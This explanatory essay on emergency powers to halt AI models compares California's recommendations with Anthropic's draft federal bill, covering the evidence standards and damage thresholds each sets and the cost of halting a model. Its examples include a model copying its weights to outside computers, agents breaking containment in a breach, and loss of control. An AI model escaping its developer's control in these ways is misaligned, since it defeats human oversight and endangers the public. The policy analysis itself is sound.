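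Trustworthy measurements are also hard to get. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after four METR staff had spent 11 weeks there. METR concluded that AI development at the company, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know the exact size of the effect.

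In November 2026, California released recommendations that include authority to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If a cap applied once the pace of research doubled, outsiders could not have used METR's published study to check whether Anthropic had reached that point. The state also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Computing power is easier to verify than the pace of research, but it's a poorer guide to danger because a developer could make its automated research more efficient without using more computing power.

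A clear trigger and a reliable test are useless if the promised response does not follow. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Break-even analysis helps explain why. Suppose four similar developers each contribute a quarter of the danger. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole cost but removes at most a quarter of the danger, and less if its customers move to the other three. A law that made all four pause could remove most of the danger, and none of them would lose customers to the others. Anthropic's decision is therefore stronger evidence against relying on voluntary commitments than against if-then rules in general.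 Legislatures can weaken legal duties too, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but they normally have to change a law in public, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy.

Companies sometimes follow through. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's hacking abilities after concluding that the model had reached the Critical threshold, even though no American law required it to.

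### The proof needed to halt a model

Stopping a model that people already use is one of the most disruptive responses. Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would let a government do this before a catastrophe happens, but they require different proof.

California's recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown, but press accounts differ on how strong the evidence must be. UA.News, relying on Turkey's Anadolu Agency, describes the standard as "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control, while other accounts say "credible" evidence. The difference could decide a case. If one engineer with a good record reported that a model was copying itself to outside computers, that would be credible evidence, but most judges would probably want logs or a second witness before calling it compelling.

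Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. Independent evaluators would inspect developers and have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

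| | California's recommendations | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | An imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Cause of the danger | Examples include major cyberattacks | Only a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control |
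| Who decides | State officials, if the developer cannot or will not contain the danger | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When the model stops | At once, while any court challenge continues | After the judge orders it |

Even the meaning of "imminent" is uncertain. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the required risk as "near-term", which could include an attack that experts expect in several months. A judge who read "imminent" strictly might want signs that an attack was only days away.

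Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. The thresholds can also produce odd results, because they depend on the size of a disaster and not its probability. A fault certain to kill 40 people, a loss of about $550 million, would not qualify, while a 5% chance of killing 60 people, an expected loss of about $41 million, might. Families could still sue over the 40 deaths, but only after they happened.

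Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has defended the company's draft bill. He says the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He adds that the bill's casualty and damage figures come from California law. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so the government should halt the model first and argue in court afterward. Cimino compares the proposed power to existing emergency rules on workplace safety, but thezvi notes that under those rules a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

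According to Cimino, developers would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems, so Thezvi goes too far in also arguing that the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered anything under thresholds this high. The power to halt a model also depends on the damage it might do next, so the Commerce Department could use the breach as evidence that the same agents might attack a hospital. But it would still have to persuade a judge that an attack above the thresholds was imminent. According to Baker Botts, the incidents that leading developers have disclosed have not so far caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

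A longer halt should require stronger evidence. Under the workplace safety law, a temporary order issued without notice can last at most five days. If a model earns $10 million a day, a five-day halt costs $50 million in lost sales. When the developer can fix the fault in that time, the halt breaks even if it removes a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss. A two-week halt would need to remove a 14% chance. A year-long halt would cost $3.65 billion, so preventing even a certain loss of $1 billion would not justify it. Losses to customers would raise all of these figures. A law could therefore let officials stop a model for a few days on credible evidence but require compelling evidence for a longer halt.

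California's recommendations would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and to lift any order once the immediate danger had passed, according to UA.News. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order in the meantime.

The US government has already halted models without meeting either standard. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic stopped access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export restrictions and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them. Anthropic's draft would explicitly bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Cimino says the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Courts might have to decide whether an export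 restriction that forces a developer to withdraw a model counts as suspending the model.

Other members of Congress are working on similar powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill that would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The paper points out that such phrases call for judgment and cannot be measured directly. A statute could reduce this uncertainty by listing events that normally meet the standard, such as a model copying its weights to a computer its developer does not control. Officials would still need some discretion, because the next emergency may not resemble anything on the list.

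None of these orders would do much about a model that people have already downloaded. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that California's recommendations describe models already running on independent servers as hard to disable. The last chance to stop an open model is before its release, when the public has not yet used it and signs of an imminent attack are unlikely. A law that always requires such signs would in effect exempt open models from emergency orders. To cover them, legislators would have to let officials delay a release because of what a model did in tests.
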